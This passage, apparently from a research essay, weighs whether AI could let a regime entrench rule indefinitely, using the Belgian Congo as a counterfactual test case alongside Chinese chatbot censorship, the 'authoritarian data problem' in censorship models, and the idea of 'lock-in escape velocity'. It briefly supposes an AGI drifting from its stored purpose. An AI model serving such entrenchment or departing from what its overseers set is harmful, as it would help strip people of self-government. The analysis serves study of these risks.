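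An AI that never aged would avoid the succession problem that worried Caplan, which would help it keep its purpose. For human dictators, the gain from not aging may be modest. Finnveden and colleagues cite an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most fall for other reasons. A stored purpose also has to be applied to new circumstances. If Belgium had told an AGI in 1908 to make Belgium prosperous, the AGI might have advised leaving the Congo in 1960, since the Belgian government hoped to keep its influence there at less cost. Only a system whose goal was continued rule would be sure to keep the colony. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime very afraid of drift could refuse to consider unsettling arguments and even halt philosophy and technology. Such a regime would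 fall behind any rivals it had.

### Would people think of it anyway?

Colonized people know that foreigners rule them without having to read about it, because they deal with the tax collector and see who gets the good jobs. But resentment is not yet a demand for a state, so an AI curator could steer people towards milder remedies, such as asking for a different governor. That might work for some time, since many colonial subjects began with milder demands. They moved on to demanding independence after their rulers refused, however, and a curator could not hide the refusal from the people who had asked.

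A more serious reply is that the subjects might not notice they were being ruled. Colonial officials were conspicuous because they usually spoke another language, looked different and lived in separate districts. People who get their news, advice and entertainment from a pleasant assistant in their own language may see no foreign ruler behind it. Without a visible foreign ruler, they would lack one of the main things that suggested self-rule to colonized peoples. The colonial record has no close parallel to this situation.

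MacAskill expects the subjects of a dictatorship with AGI to support it because the rulers will have designed them to. Most of these subjects would probably be AI systems, and rulers might eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children too. Such a society would be what Ord calls a desired dystopia, and it would not need censorship. But designing minds goes far beyond curating what existing people read.

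Censorship can also make people curious, as it did when China blocked Instagram. An AI can avoid this by giving a bland answer where an older censor would have left a gap. During the protest in Jiangyou in 2025, many people noticed posts vanishing from Weibo. The China Media Project describes chatbots as a less visible form of control that was taking shape at the same time. But Chinese chatbots do not always hide their censorship well. Pan told Truex that she once asked DeepSeek about visiting a section of the Great Wall. When the conversation reached Mao Zedong, the whole chat disappeared, including the ticket prices and opening times she had wanted.

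### What censors fail to learn

A ruler who silences complaints finds it harder to learn what people think. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether AI solves this problem. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* that Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a Chinese social media company's own model for detecting politically sensitive text. The model was trained on what people were willing to say in public after years of censorship, so its training data included few examples of what they might say when they were angry enough to stop being careful.

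In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang says that the AI became less accurate as censorship and repression increased. The problem was worse in a crisis, when a censor would need the AI most. Training the model on more censored posts hardly helped, but training it on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which was not under Chinese censorship, helped significantly. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in a later conference abstract, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

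Rulers have some ways around it. Farrell mentions secret opinion polls and petition systems, which let officials learn what people think without informing the public. A government could also read private messages without censoring them, although people who suspected this would become more careful. Newer language models are trained on text from around the world, so they may depend less on what one country's citizens dare to write. That is a reasonable guess, but Yang's experiment did not test it.

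If Yang is right, two of the premises work against each other. The censor gets better at recognising dissent by learning from people who can speak freely, and under a world regime there would be none left. It would still have archives, but these would slowly go out of date as slang and allusions changed.

### Leaks, including from the AI itself

Roberts thinks AI makes control easier in one respect, because most people in China go to a few models for answers, as people once relied on a few television channels. But Pan notes that many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and retrain them to remove some of the political limits. Governments could restrict the computers needed to do this, and most people would never bother to try. Still, one person who did could answer questions for many others, much as one reader of *Kesari* served a village.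 Finnveden and colleagues assume that a dominant regime would ban rival AI, but such a ban would be much harder to enforce while several countries were publishing their own models.

The curator might also raise the idea of self-rule on its own. A system must represent a claim to self-rule in some way to recognise it, and an AI adviser that reasons about justice or good government could reach the same claim unprompted. Pan's experience suggests how this can look, since DeepSeek had already brought up Mao when the chat was deleted. A ruler could instead use a narrow program that only labels text, but people would find it much less useful than a full assistant and would have more reason to look for an assistant elsewhere. Finnveden and colleagues think it unlikely, but possible, that exposure to certain arguments would make even a loyal AGI unstable, in which case the regime would have to keep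 those arguments from its AI systems as well as its subjects.

### The Congo again, with a curator

The Congo's last years under Belgium are a good test case, because Belgium had already tried to keep its subjects isolated. Suppose that from January 1956 it also had an AI that controlled everything printed, broadcast or sent electronically in the colony, answered questions in every local language, and reported suspicious talk near any device. Everything else stays the same, including human soldiers and clerks, free neighbouring countries and a free press in Belgium. The last column of the table is conjecture.

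| What happened | Step | Could the curator have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of évolués published manifestos in 1956 | Formation | No, because the authors already had the idea |
| Readers learned of the manifestos | Transmission | Mostly, outside the authors' own circles |
| ABAKO won most African districts of the capital in December 1957 | Coordination | Partly, by hiding the totals, but voters would still talk |
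| De Gaulle offered independence across the river in August 1958 | Transmission | Only for a while, because people crossed the river |
| Lumumba reported back from Accra to a crowd in December 1958 | Transmission and coordination | Only if police acted on its warning |
| Riots and boycotts spread in 1959 | Coordination | Partly, by slowing news between districts |
| Belgium agreed to independence in January 1960 | Recognition | No, because the decision was made in Brussels |

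The curator would have come too late to stop these ideas from forming, because évolués had been making political demands since 1944. Starting earlier might not have helped much. ABAKO began as a cultural association, and a system that treated every such club as a threat would have angered the people Belgium relied on to run the colony.

Such an AI would have affected coordination most. Lumumba's party was trying to organise a colony the size of western Europe, and without newspapers, letters or telephones its branches would have struggled to act together. But in the capital, people could see for themselves that their neighbours were staying away from the courts and markets. The most likely result is more local risings, fewer national parties and a later independence, though no one can say how much later.

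An AI curator that gave Belgian officials honest reports might have helped them more than one that silenced the Congolese. With better information, the government might have allowed the ABAKO meeting whose ban set off the riots, or begun negotiating sooner, though neither step would have kept the Congo under Belgian rule.

Having the AI curate information in Belgium too might not have changed the outcome either. Years of reassuring official news about the Congo had not made Belgians willing to fight for it. To block recognition, the AI would also have had to influence the United States, the Soviet Union and the UN majority that condemned colonial rule that December.

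### Stopping people from acting

If Belgium had also had machines that could replace its clerks and soldiers, the boycotts would not have brought down the administration, the army could not have mutinied, and no Belgian family would have had to send a son to fight. Belgium could then have held the Congo, at least until another power intervened, even though nearly everyone there would still have wanted self-government.

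This kind of control is closer to what governments are building now. Roberts describes a shift in China towards preventive repression, in which the authorities follow people with a record of dissent and try to stop them before they act. Pan cautions that China was doing this before generative AI, and that no one yet knows whether the new systems make it more efficient. According to ScienceBlog, the economists who found that Chinese police buy more facial-recognition technology after unrest also think these purchases encourage further innovation. If so, a failed protest can lead to better tools for stopping later ones.

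Control by force could also give leaders more time. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years and use those years to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such periods would add up to 10,230 years, but if each had a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting through all ten would be only about 60 per cent.

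A regime that relied on force would also have to maintain it constantly, because its subjects would be ready to act if it failed, as Koreans were when Japan surrendered in 1945.
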